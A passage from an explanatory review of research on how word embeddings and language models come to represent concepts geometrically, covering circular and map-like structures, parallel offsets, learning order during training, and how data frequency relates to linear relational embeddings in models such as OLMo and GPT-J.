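*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* extends the proof to other symmetries. For major and minor chords, the symmetries of transposition and inversion lead to the circle of fifths from music theory. For objects in the night sky, rotational symmetry leads to a sphere.

### Circles and maps in language models

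Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues compared these predictions with activations in Gemma 2 2B, a later model than the Gemma 2B used in the hierarchy test. They used short prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months formed a circle and the years formed an open curve, as in the word embeddings. For states, they also tested EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns whole texts into vectors, and again found patterns that vary slowly across the map.

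The exceptions have plausible causes. Gemma 2 2B tokenizes years digit by digit, so 1735 and 1835 have similar activations although they are a century apart. Its strongest direction for states reflected whether the name had one token or two, and the group left that direction out of the comparison. "May" was out of place when the prompt was only that word, but it moved into the circle over successive layers when the prompt made clear that it was a month. A theory of fixed word vectors does not explain this last effect.

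Word embeddings still arrange the months in a circle when all direct evidence about pairs of months is deleted, because words such as "ski" and "beach" carry the same seasonal information. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle in a small table, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore the months' order.

The theory predicts positions only for the words themselves. Researchers dispute whether models also use the space between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the weekdays using 49,678 web excerpts that end in the name of a day. Activations that fall between two days might reflect movement around a ring, or they might arise because the context shifts the whole arrangement.

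A model can also represent a concept as a circle without using the circle to calculate. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B represents months in a circle but works out "six months after August" with the same base-10 addition it uses for ordinary numbers. This fits the view that the statistics of text are enough to explain the circle.

### What happens to parallel offsets

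Trees and circles don't generally produce parallel offsets. If the months lie on a perfect circle, the step from January to February points in exactly the opposite direction to the step from July to August. Vector arithmetic then gives the wrong month, because July + February − January lands at 156 degrees, counting from January, which is closer to June at 150 degrees than to the correct answer, August, at 210. Rotating by 30 degrees always gives the next month, so an affine map such as an LRE can represent this relation even though a constant offset can't.

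The tree gives a similar result. With the fitted curve, the offset from "animal" to "bird" and the offset from "plant" to "flower" have a cosine of only 0.03, so there is no common direction for "more specific". The direction that separates birds from fish does not distinguish flowers from trees.

These structures can exist alongside parallelograms. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues analysed a model in which each word has a season and a set of binary attributes, all of which independently affect its neighbours. The PMI table is then a sum of separate terms, so the waves and the binary attributes occupy different modes.

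### From finished models to training

None of these measurements track a model during training, so the predicted learning order comes from combining them with the rule that word2vec-style models learn modes in order of eigenvalue. If the seven words of the organism tree were the whole vocabulary and every mode started with a variance of 0.0001, the model would half learn the plant–animal split at time 3.8 and the two finer splits at 5.4. In the four-season example, it would half learn the circle at 6.1 and the saddle at 20.7.

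This order may not hold in a real vocabulary, because the theorems rank directions among a chosen group of words, while training follows the modes of the table for all words. The strength of a contrast within the group is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of the full modes it draws on, so a model can learn much of a weaker contrast before a stronger one. For example, one contrast might have strength 2.7, all from a single mode with eigenvalue 2.7. Another might have strength 1.8, with 1% of its weight on a mode with eigenvalue 100 and the rest on modes with eigenvalues near 0.8. The mode with eigenvalue 100 supplies 1.0 of the 1.8, so the model learns more than half of the weaker contrast long before it learns the stronger one.

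Models are still more likely to learn broad distinctions first. A contrast's eigenvalue grows with the number of words that share it, and many more words help distinguish plants from animals than daisies from poppies. Nava and Wyart also found that the decline with tree distance persists when they keep only the strongest modes of M*. Since a smaller model resembles a larger one stopped early, this suggests that some hierarchical structure is present early in training. For US states, low-dimensional word embeddings reflected geography more faithfully than high-dimensional ones, so the map may be clearest partway through training.

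No published study appears to have tested directly whether language models learn the broad splits of a taxonomy before the fine ones. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *Learning to Read Out*. They trained probes on the unembeddings of Pythia-160M, a small model with public checkpoints, to recognise 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy rose from 0.499 at the start of the model's training to 0.874 at the end, where chance is 0.5. All 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training.

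This shows that broad categories emerge early, but not that they emerge before finer ones, because all the categories belong to one level. The criterion was also lenient, because accuracy only had to reach 0.55 and exceed its starting value by at least 0.05 for three checkpoints in a row. Of the 35 categories, 33 made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000, a period with only four public checkpoints, so an order among them would be hard to see.

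Larger models also acquire word structure early. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, examined 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. Within 10,000 steps, the distances between Pythia's input embeddings agreed with human similarity ratings about as well as they ever would. The study also found that the embeddings of frequent words settle faster than those of rare words. General words such as "animal" are often more frequent than specific ones such as "poppy", so broad categories could emerge first for that reason alone. The study didn't compare levels of a taxonomy, but any such comparison would have to control for word frequency.

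Two other studies have results that seem to conflict. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that a simplified next-token model, trained on simplified children's stories, learns broader semantic categories faster than finer ones. This matches the predicted order, but the setting is much closer to the solvable theory than to a full language model.

*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Among 100 features sampled at each checkpoint, the number tied to single tokens increased first, and the number covering synonyms or related words increased later. This measures how many words activate a feature, not which split of a taxonomy the model learns first, so it doesn't show that fine distinctions are learned before coarse ones. For example, a model could separate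 animals from plants early along one direction and only later develop a distinct feature for animals.

A direct test would follow the sampled WordNet trees through the public checkpoints and measure the variance along each level of splits, using words of similar frequency. If the fine splits reached half their final variance before the broad ones, that would be evidence against the theory. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) uses linear maps to recover WordNet distances from activations, and similar maps could extend the test beyond the unembeddings.

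## Does the account extend to next-token prediction?

The theory of word2vec-style models extends only partly to next-token prediction. Researchers can prove that a simplified next-token model learns stronger directions before weaker ones, but only after replacing the usual loss with an easier one. With the usual loss, they have observed the same order in small experiments. Large language models do learn simple word statistics first, although the statistics tested so far aren't quite the ones word2vec uses.

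### What changes

Word2vec's data fit into a square, symmetric table of word pairs. A language model predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, so its data form a table with one row per word and one column per context. "The dog bit the" and "the man bit the" are separate columns. Contexts far outnumber words, and most long contexts occur only once.

Word2vec stores its word vectors and adjusts each one directly. A language model computes the vector for each context through many layers, and all contexts share the weights of those layers. Changing the weights to improve one context's vector therefore changes many others.

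Language models are usually trained with cross-entropy loss. The model multiplies the context's vector by each word's output vector to get a score called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual next word. A probability of exactly zero would require an infinitely low logit, so the vectors can keep growing throughout training. By contrast, each mode in the solvable word2vec-style model stops growing at its eigenvalue.

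That model also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas language models typically use adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. This could reverse the order in which modes are learned. Suppose each mode has its own single weight and all weights move at the same speed. A mode with eigenvalue 4 has to grow to length 2 and a mode with eigenvalue 1 only to length 1, so the weaker mode finishes first. In a real network every weight contributes to many modes, so a complete reversal is unlikely, but the theory no longer guarantees the original order.

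### A model with free context vectors

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) simplifies the problem by leaving out the network's layers. Each distinct context gets its own vector, which training can move freely, as if the network could produce any vector for any context. If W has one row per word and H has one column per context, the product WH contains all the logits, so training factorises a matrix, as in word2vec.

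The support matrix S has a 1 where a word follows a context at least once in the training data and a 0 everywhere else. Subtracting each column's average gives the centred support matrix S̃. Zhao and others showed in earlier work that, with enough dimensions and a penalty on large weights that shrinks to zero, the part of the logits that grows without limit depends only on S. They use S̃ as a stand-in for this part and justify this by proof in symmetric cases and by experiment in others.

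In this limit, a word that followed a context once counts as much as one that followed it a thousand times. A finite gap between logits can produce any probability above zero, but only an unlimited gap can produce a probability of zero, so the zeros eventually dominate.

Here is an invented support matrix for four words. The columns stand for contexts of the form "The … is a".

| | animal | plant | mammal | fish | flower | tree |
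|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| trout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| rose | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| pine | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, the modes are pairs of singular vectors, here one over words and one over contexts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis call these modes concepts. After centring, the strongest mode separates cat and trout from rose and pine, with a singular value of √3 ≈ 1.73. The modes that separate cat from trout and rose from pine each have a singular value of 1. All six contexts contribute to the broad split, but only two contribute to each finer one.

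### What is exact and what is only observed

Zhao and Thrampoulidis replace cross-entropy with the squared loss ‖S̃ − WH‖² to derive the order of learning. The model then becomes a two-layer linear network with a separate input unit for each context. Its inputs are whitened, as Saxe and colleagues require, so each mode follows their S-curve. With a learning rate of 1 and a starting strength of 0.0001, the model in the example has half learned the animal–plant split by time 2.8 and the two finer contrasts by 4.6. Here too, the curve is exact only if the starting weights line up with the modes, but random starting weights gave similar results in experiments.

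Cross-entropy has no such solution, because each mode's growth depends on the others. In simulations, the singular values of the logits grew without limit, and those that became largest started growing earliest.

The squared loss has another weakness as a model of early training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis chose S̃ as its target because cross-entropy leads there in the end. At the start, when all the logits are zero, cross-entropy pushes the logit of word z in context j in proportion to

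π_j (p_zj − 1/V)

where π_j is the frequency of the context, p_zj is the probability that z follows it, and V is the number of words. Suppose "cat" follows "The animal is a" 99% of the time and "trout" 1% of the time. With four words, the term in brackets is 0.74 for "cat" and −0.24 for "trout". Training therefore initially lowers the logit for "trout", although S treats the two words alike. The singular values of S̃ may not predict which modes appear first if word frequencies are this uneven.

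Frequency also matters within the squared-loss theory. If half the classes have ten times as many examples as the rest, the singular values are 3.16 for contrasts among common classes, 2.35 for the contrast between common and rare classes, and 1 for contrasts among rare classes. Zhao and Thrampoulidis could make the model learn all these contrasts at the same time by reweighting the examples. A broad category may therefore come first simply because the data contain more examples of it, so the order of learning is not a fixed property of the concepts.

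### Experiments on text

The most direct test of the coarse-to-fine order used a two-layer transformer with 128-dimensional vectors and sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". By epoch 20, the model could tell contexts that call for an animal from those that call for a plant. It learned narrower categories, such as organisms that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200. A transformer has shared weights and attention, so the order isn't limited to models with free context vectors. But these sentences were built from a hierarchy, which ordinary text follows much less neatly.

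Zhao and Thrampoulidis also computed S̃ for parts of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and WikiText-2, drawn from Wikipedia. Each table had 1,000 words and 10,000 frequent contexts of two to six tokens. Single modes were hard to interpret, but combinations made sense. In TinyStories, words with positive values on both of the first two modes were verbs. The third mode separated past from present tense, and the fifth separated "-ing" forms from other present-tense verbs. Tense is also spread over several modes in word2vec-style models.

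The main difference is that the strongest modes here are mostly grammatical, whereas in word2vec-style models of Wikipedia they correspond to topics. Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute this to the small samples and short contexts. The task is probably another reason, because the next word depends heavily on grammar, while the words in a surrounding window mostly reflect the topic.

*Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018), an early study of recurrent language models, supports this. It found that the models learned parts of speech before topics. Stronger modes may therefore also come first in language models, even though the modes themselves differ. If so, the eigenvalues of word2vec's table are a poor guide to the order in which a language model learns.

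The theory also assumes at least as many dimensions as words, but the smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions for about 50,000 tokens. In a synthetic test with three dimensions and squared loss, the model learned the three strongest modes, but Zhao and Thrampoulidis leave the general case open. A model with free context vectors also can't handle a context it has never seen, while a language model has to handle new contexts nearly all the time.

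### Why concept offsets might become parallel

The order of modes does not explain why offsets should be parallel. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) address this question directly in an earlier paper, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. Their theory describes each word as a list of binary concepts, much like the attribute model of word2vec, except that the concepts may depend on each other. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word can be "king" or "queen".

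Their first result concerns log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. If a context has vector f, and g(king) and g(queen) are the output vectors of the two words, the model's log-odds are

log [ p(king) / p(queen) ] = f · (g(king) − g(queen))

Suppose the log-odds of male to female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the word's other attributes. Then the offsets from queen to king and from woman to man have the same inner product with the vector of each such context, so they are parallel within the space those vectors span. This is essentially the equal-ratios argument for word2vec, with contexts in place of neighbouring words.

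Independent concepts satisfy this condition, but real text easily violates it. If "king" appears four times as often as "queen" in a corpus, and "man" appears as often as "woman", the log-odds are 1.39 for king versus queen and 0 for man versus woman.

Jiang and colleagues' second result uses contexts that fix the concept, where the wrong word should have zero probability. It doesn't need matched log-odds. For the wrong word's probability to approach zero, the offset from queen to king must have an increasingly positive inner product with male contexts and an increasingly negative one with female contexts. This amounts to a classification problem, and gradient descent is known to turn the solution towards the direction that separates the two groups by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the context vectors, so it is the same for every word pair.

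For example, let the male context be (1, 1) and the female context (−1, 1). Two offsets start at (0, 1) and (0, −1), pointing in opposite directions. Gradient descent increases the first coordinate of both and shrinks the second towards zero. When the first coordinate reaches 1, the offsets are about (1, 0.42) and (1, −0.42), with a cosine of 0.70. When it reaches 2, the cosine is 0.99. Growth then slows, and each further unit of length takes nearly three times as long as the last.

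The proof covers only a small part of next-token prediction, in which each value of the concept has one context and that context leaves every other concept open. If the context vectors are also trained, and all the vectors start at right angles with equal lengths, the word offsets also become parallel to the difference between the two context vectors. In full training, many other contexts affect the same offsets, and the theorem doesn't give the size of their effect.

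Jiang and colleagues therefore simulated the complete problem with three to seven concepts and randomly generated dependencies between them. The average cosine between output offsets for the same concept was between 0.97 and 1.00, and it rose quickly as the loss fell. The cosine between output and context offsets was between 0.97 and 0.99. Log-odds generally don't match when the dependencies are random, so these results favour the explanation based on gradient descent. Training with Adam, an adaptive optimiser, gave a similar pattern.

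The alignment was weaker in LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta. Jiang and colleagues tested 27 concepts and found that output offsets for the same concept were partly aligned, while those for different concepts were nearly at right angles. They also compared passages with their translations in the 7-billion-parameter version. The average difference between French and Spanish passages was more closely aligned with the French–Spanish word offset than with unrelated ones. They suggest that the cosines were lower than in the simulations because language is more complex and some concepts may need more than one dimension.

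### Noisy targets and many layers

Under Yang and colleagues' squared-loss theory, alignment can also be imperfect because concepts interact in both the inputs and the targets. The interactions in the targets can be substantial in next-token prediction, because each target is a sample from a distribution rather than a clean label. The LLaMA-2 results fit this explanation, but they would also fit Jiang and colleagues' theory if training had stopped well before its limit.

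Yang and colleagues also extend their theory to deep linear networks. Let α_x and α_y be the cosines between the offsets in the inputs and in the targets. If all L hidden layers contribute equally to the growth of each mode, the cosine α in the last hidden layer ends at

arctanh α = [ arctanh α_x + L · arctanh α_y ] / (L + 1)

If α_x is 0.2 and α_y is 0.8, the final cosine is 0.57 with one hidden layer and 0.75 with six. Depth therefore makes offsets more parallel when they are more parallel in the targets than in the inputs.

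Real networks also apply a nonlinear function in each layer. For two common types of function, Yang and colleagues proved that in very wide two-layer networks, applying the function can't make positively aligned offsets more parallel and usually makes them less so. They tested this in Gemma 4 E2B by removing the nonlinear function from the feed-forward block just before the activations they measured. Offsets became more parallel for all 18 concepts. Each concept was a pair of languages, such as English and Spanish, with 80 word pairs. This result supports one step of the theory but doesn't test the order of learning, because the model was already trained.

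### From word pairs to longer sequences

One possible extension of the word2vec theory would treat next-token prediction as learning a sparse tensor, a table with more than two indices. Predicting a token from the three before it requires four indices, and longer contexts require many more. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the four-index tensor has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries, and a corpus of 300 billion tokens can fill at most one in 20 million of them. Summing the entries over two indices gives a matrix of word pairs. A model with free context vectors instead flattens the tensor into a matrix, which doesn't account for the words that contexts share. Working with the tensor directly would be harder, because keeping the strongest components gives the best approximation of a matrix but not, in general, of a tensor.

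If the theory extends to next-token prediction, language models should learn simple word statistics before complex ones. The simplest are n-gram frequencies, which measure how often each sequence of n tokens occurs. Unigram frequencies describe single words, and bigram frequencies describe adjacent pairs. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) proves that n-gram frequencies are the text equivalent of means, covariances and higher moments.

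They then generated artificial text from the unigram or bigram frequencies of the training data and measured how well Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, predicted it at successive checkpoints. The loss fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for unigram text than for bigram text. It then rose until about step 1,000, presumably because the models' predictions had become more specific to real language. Later it fell again, apparently because the models had learned to infer the statistics of the artificial text from the preceding tokens.

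Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints, including some from non-transformer models (Mamba and RWKV). They found the same progression. The models' predictions correlated most strongly with unigram frequencies at first, then with bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. Word frequency, 5-gram probability and semantic similarity together explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities early in training, and at least half of it at every checkpoint after the first steps.

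Semantic similarity is the most relevant of the three measures. Michaelov and colleagues computed it as the cosine between a word's vector and the average vector of the words before it, using fastText, a method that builds on word2vec. The effect of similarity emerged at about the same time as that of word frequency and persisted, even after they accounted for unigrams and 5-grams. Language models' predictions therefore correlate with word2vec-like similarity very early in training, but this does not show that the models' internal vectors already have the same geometry.

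Bigrams are also an imperfect substitute for word2vec's statistics, which include pairs of words several positions apart as well as adjacent ones. Belrose and colleagues left out pairs with a gap, such as "the … dog", because including them would have taken too much memory.

A theoretical result suggests why a transformer might learn statistics about individual words first. *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a one-layer transformer trained to detect whether two particular words both occur in a text. With cross-entropy loss and random starting weights, the layer after attention first learns a score for each word, while attention barely changes. These scores can be enough to detect the pair. For example, if the two words score 1 each and a word present in every text scores −1.5, the total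 is positive only when both words occur. Attention begins to link the two words only later. The task is classification rather than next-token prediction, so the result is suggestive at most.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues infer from similar studies that language models build context-dependent representations on top of coarse word-pair statistics. This would explain why the circles and maps found in word embeddings also appear in language models. But models don't keep everything they learn early. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studies a neuron that responds to German text. The neuron formed early, partly because it helped the model match the frequencies of German words. Many other neurons that detect particular contexts also formed early, but the model later unlearned them. An early concept direction could disappear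 in the same way, so finding it at an early checkpoint doesn't guarantee that the final model uses it.

### Which predictions researchers have tested on transformers

In these studies, evidence from training checkpoints best supports the predictions about word statistics, while most of the evidence on geometry comes from fully trained models.

| Prediction | Evidence from transformers | Covers training? |
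|---|---|---|
| Simple word statistics come before complex ones | Pythia and GPT-2 checkpoints | Yes |
| Broad categories come before fine ones | Two-layer transformer on artificial sentences | Yes |
| Co-occurrence predicts trees and circles | Gemma and Llama models | No |
| Offsets for the same concept are parallel | Partial alignment in LLaMA-2 | No |
| Modes appear in order of singular value | None; simulations with free context vectors | – |
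| Offsets become more parallel, then less so | None; a convolutional image network | – |

Testing the order in which a language model learns the modes would require computing the singular vectors from its training text, then measuring its output vectors along each one at successive checkpoints. Zhao and Thrampoulidis judged that this calculation would take too much computation for GPT-2's training data and analysed the finished model's vectors instead. Using a sample of frequent words and contexts would make it feasible, but the sample's modes can differ from those of the full table.

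## How often must a relation appear in the data before it becomes linear?

In OLMo-7B, a factual relation such as country and capital is almost always linear once its subjects and answers have appeared together about 1,000 times on average. Merullo and colleagues found this threshold by counting facts in the training data and comparing the counts with eight checkpoints. "Linear" here means that a linear relational embedding (LRE) describes the relation well, a weaker condition than parallel offsets.

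### How an LRE approximates a relation

To get from the middle-layer vector s for "Miles Davis" to the final-layer vector o that yields "trumpet", a model computes a complicated nonlinear function, o = F(s). An LRE replaces it with

o ≈ Ws + b

where the matrix W and the vector b are the same for every musician.

Hernandez and colleagues take W from the model's own derivatives instead of training it. The Jacobian J₁ of F at a subject s₁ is a table of how much each coordinate of o changes in response to a small change in each coordinate of s. Close to s₁,

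F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁) = J₁s + [F(s₁) − J₁s₁]

which already has the form Ws + b. Averaging J and the bracket over eight subjects gives W and b. The result tends to underestimate how strongly o responds to s, probably because a transformer rescales its vectors between layers. A factor β, usually greater than 1, corrects for this by multiplying W.

Faithfulness compares the top prediction from Ws + b with the model's own. Causality runs the map backwards. To change "trumpet" to "guitar", one takes the final vector o′ that the model produces for a guitarist such as Cat Stevens and computes

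Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

and adds Δs to the vector for Miles Davis. An exact inverse would amplify noise, since it multiplies a direction that W shrinks to a hundredth by 100. Hernandez and colleagues therefore invert only the strongest directions of W and choose their number separately for each relation.

The formula for Δs doesn't include the vector b, so causality tests only W. Merullo and colleagues' thresholds are based on causality and therefore don't reflect b, the part of an LRE that corresponds to a shared offset.

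### When an LRE implies parallel offsets

The offset from a subject to its answer is

o − s = (W − I)s + b

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. If W equals I, the offset is b for every subject, as in the textbook picture of word2vec. A constant offset is thus a special case of an LRE. With any other W, the offset generally depends on the subject.

For example, suppose W triples the first coordinate and keeps the second, and b is (0, 1). The subject (1, 0) maps to (3, 1), and (−1, 0) maps to (−3, 1). The LRE is perfect, but the offsets are (2, 1) and (−2, 1), which have a cosine of −0.6.

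Hernandez and colleagues' comparison suggested that a constant offset is not enough to represent real relations. For relations between forms of a word, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that multiplying by the matrix W without adding the vector b worked nearly as well as the full LRE in GPT-J and Llama-7B. In ordinary word embeddings, *Rotate King to get Queen* (2019) also found that linear maps solve analogies more accurately than constant offsets.

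There may still be a constant offset between two relations. Rohweder and colleagues studied 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, fitting one LRE for capitals and another for largest cities. The capital LRE gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22 countries. Replacing its W with the W from the largest-city LRE still gave 12 correct capitals, whereas b alone gave none. In this test, W mainly carried information about the country, and b determined which city the map produced.

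If the two matrices were identical, the final vectors for "capital" and "largest city" would differ by the same amount for every country. The reverse swap worked less well and reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8.

### Counting facts in the training data

Merullo and colleagues started with 25 factual relations containing 10,488 different subjects and answers. They dropped the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of its answers were Antarctica.

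OLMo's developers publish its training data in the order the model processes it, so the researchers could reconstruct what OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B had seen by each checkpoint. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its answer appeared in the same training sequence. The search took about a day on 900 processors. For GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, they had to count the documents in its full dataset that contained both. The two methods agreed closely for the finished OLMo model.

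"France" and "Paris" can co-occur in unrelated sentences of the same sequence, so a co-occurrence doesn't necessarily state the fact. The researchers relied on earlier evidence that co-occurrence is a good proxy for statements of a fact. It is a worse proxy for common-sense relations, because a text can describe what historians do without using the exact phrase "researching history". For eight such relations, the correlation between co-occurrence and causality was only 0.42.

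The researchers fitted each relation's LRE to the same eight examples at every checkpoint, even if the model answered some of them incorrectly. LREs fitted to wrong answers worked about as well as those fitted to right ones, so scores from different checkpoints are comparable even though early models get many facts wrong.

### The thresholds

For the factual relations, co-occurrence had a correlation of 0.82 with causality. The correlation was 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for that of the answer alone. Merullo and colleagues call a relation nearly perfectly linear if its causality is above 0.9. Average causality exceeded this level above the following numbers of co-occurrences:

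- about 1,000 for OLMo-7B
- about 2,000 for GPT-J
- about 4,000 for OLMo-1B

These thresholds held regardless of when a relation reached them. Some relations were already above the threshold at the first checkpoint, about 2% of the way through training, and most of them already had good LREs. The thresholds therefore imply an order of learning. The table shows when a relation would reach them if its average pair occurred at a steady rate:

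| Co-occurrences per billion tokens | Reaches 1,000 (OLMo-7B) | Reaches 4,000 (OLMo-1B) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 billion tokens | 160 billion |
| 5 | 200 billion | 800 billion |
| 1 | 1 trillion | Not within 2 trillion |
| 0.1 | Not within 2 trillion | Not within 2 trillion |

Some relations become linear with fewer co-occurrences than the thresholds, so the thresholds are not minimum requirements. They are also averages over all the pairs in a relation, which makes them a poor guide to how often a single fact has to appear. For example, if one pair out of 100 occurs 91,000 times and the other 99 occur 90 times each, the average is about 1,000.

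The thresholds also don't directly test the theory of word2vec-style models. The eigenvalues in that theory depend on co-occurrence relative to chance, so doubling the amount of text doubles every count but leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. A rare star and its constellation may have a very high PMI after only twenty co-occurrences. However, ordinary word2vec gives more weight to frequent pairs, so it should also learn them sooner. Neither Merullo and colleagues nor Rohweder and colleagues tested PMI as a predictor of linearity.

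### Accuracy without linearity, and the reverse

The clearest exception is the relation between stars and constellations. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the LRE's causality was only 44%. The pairs occurred together about 21 times on average in the full dataset. The model can therefore recall many of these facts even though no single LRE describes how. The relation between products and the companies that make them is similar.

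Low frequency may not be the only reason, because star names are also ambiguous. Rohweder and colleagues found that "rho01 Cnc" evokes words such as "machining" and "manufacturing" in OLMo 3, because CNC also stands for computer numerical control.

A relation may also be harder to represent linearly when it has many possible answers. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its predictions more than 6% of the time. They suggest that a single layer can't reliably encode so many possible names linearly.

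Causality can also be higher than accuracy. At one point in training, the relation between foods and their countries of origin had a causality of 65% but an accuracy of 42%. This is possible because a model can respond in a regular way to changes in a subject's vector before it has learned which country belongs to which food. Such gaps consistently narrowed during training, and in the final model causality and accuracy differed by 11 percentage points on average.

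### Estimating word frequencies from a model

If LRE quality depends on frequency, it should be useful for inferring something about a language model's training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate how often a term appears in that data. One version used only the language model's accuracy and its log-probability for the right answer, while the other also used LRE scores such as faithfulness and causality. They tested both versions on relations left out of the forest's training.

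Within OLMo-7B, the version with LRE scores estimated an answer's frequency to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Its typical error, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 8, compared with about 67 without the scores.

They then trained the forest on one model and applied it to another, adjusting for the amount of training data. The table shows the share of estimates within a factor of ten:

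| Quantity and test model | With LRE scores | Without LRE scores | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer frequency, GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Answer frequency, OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Co-occurrence, GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Co-occurrence, OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The method transfers well to GPT-J when estimating answer frequency, but gives much smaller gains in the other direction. Co-occurrence is harder to estimate, even though it correlates most strongly with causality. The high scores for co-occurrence are misleading because most counts are close to the average, so always guessing the average is often right.

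Individual estimates can be far off. For "Princess Diana", which appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's data, the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The estimate for the constellation Boötes was 346 times too high. The method could indicate roughly which topics a secret dataset covers, but it is too imprecise to show whether the dataset contains a particular fact.

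### Does frequency cause linearity?

Merullo and colleagues say they can't draw causal conclusions without pretraining more models on altered data. They also tested only three models, two of them from the same family. OLMo-1B needed four times as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B, which suggests that larger models need fewer, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

Training time is one possible confounder. A relation's count can only increase from one checkpoint to the next, and most other properties of the model improve over the same period. The good LREs at the first checkpoint are evidence against this explanation, because those relations had many co-occurrences but little training time. Differences between the relations themselves could also be a confounder. For example, countries and capitals appear together frequently, but they are also well known and there are few possible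 answers.

Rohweder and colleagues provide the nearest thing to a replication. They compared faithfulness in OLMo 3 7B with document counts for 28 relations:

| Frequency measure | Rank correlation with faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Answer | 0.57 |
| Co-occurrence | 0.46 |
| Share of the subject's documents that contain the answer | 0.45 |
| Subject | 0.14 |
| Share of the answer's documents that contain the subject | −0.41 |

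Co-occurrence is again associated with linearity, but less strongly, and the frequency of the answer is the better predictor here. The studies differ in too many ways to say why. Rohweder and colleagues used faithfulness instead of causality and whole documents instead of training sequences, and they examined only the finished model. With 28 relations, the difference between 0.57 and 0.46 could also easily be due to chance.

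Comparing facts within one relation avoids some of these problems. In the test with 22 countries, the LRE gave the correct capital for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues added, which appear less often in text. The model itself answered correctly for all 22. This is consistent with an effect of frequency, but the sample is small.

The choice of method also affects which relations appear linear. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested for linear maps without using Jacobians and found that the results vary with the model, the layer and the wording of the relation. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear maps on larger sets of facts and recovered many answers about people, companies and films. A relation may therefore still have linear structure even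 if an LRE fitted to eight examples performs poorly.

### An experiment on wording

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, covering birth date, birth city, university, subject studied, employer and place of work. They trained small language models from scratch on these biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

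A model trained on one fixed biography per person could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with its sentences in random order, a model of the same size answered 96.6%.

Allen-Zhu and Li explain this result by applying a nearly linear probe to the models' activations early in each biography, before any of the six facts had appeared. The probe identified the employer almost every time in the model trained on varied biographies, but only about 2% of the time in the model trained on fixed ones, close to the rate for always guessing the most common employer. If the sentences always come in the same order, a model can predict the employer from the facts before it, such as the birth date and university, without linking it to the name, but shuffling the sentences removes this shortcut.

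A larger model, with 682 million parameters, trained on each fixed biography 1,350 times and still failed to answer the questions. That count is above the threshold of about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B. The comparison is loose, because Allen-Zhu and Li used a probe instead of an LRE, and their models were much smaller than OLMo-7B. But the experiment shows that a high count alone doesn't guarantee that a model can read a fact linearly from a name.

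Merullo and colleagues speculate that the way a text presents facts has minimal impact on LREs. These results make that doubtful. A fact that appears 1,000 times on the web usually appears in many wordings, so their counts may partly measure how varied the wording is.

Training on varied biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about people with only one biography. How well a model answers questions about a fact therefore depends on more than how often it has seen that fact. As in the deletion experiments on word embeddings, the model learns a pattern from some examples and applies it to others.

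### Offsets and analogies at checkpoints

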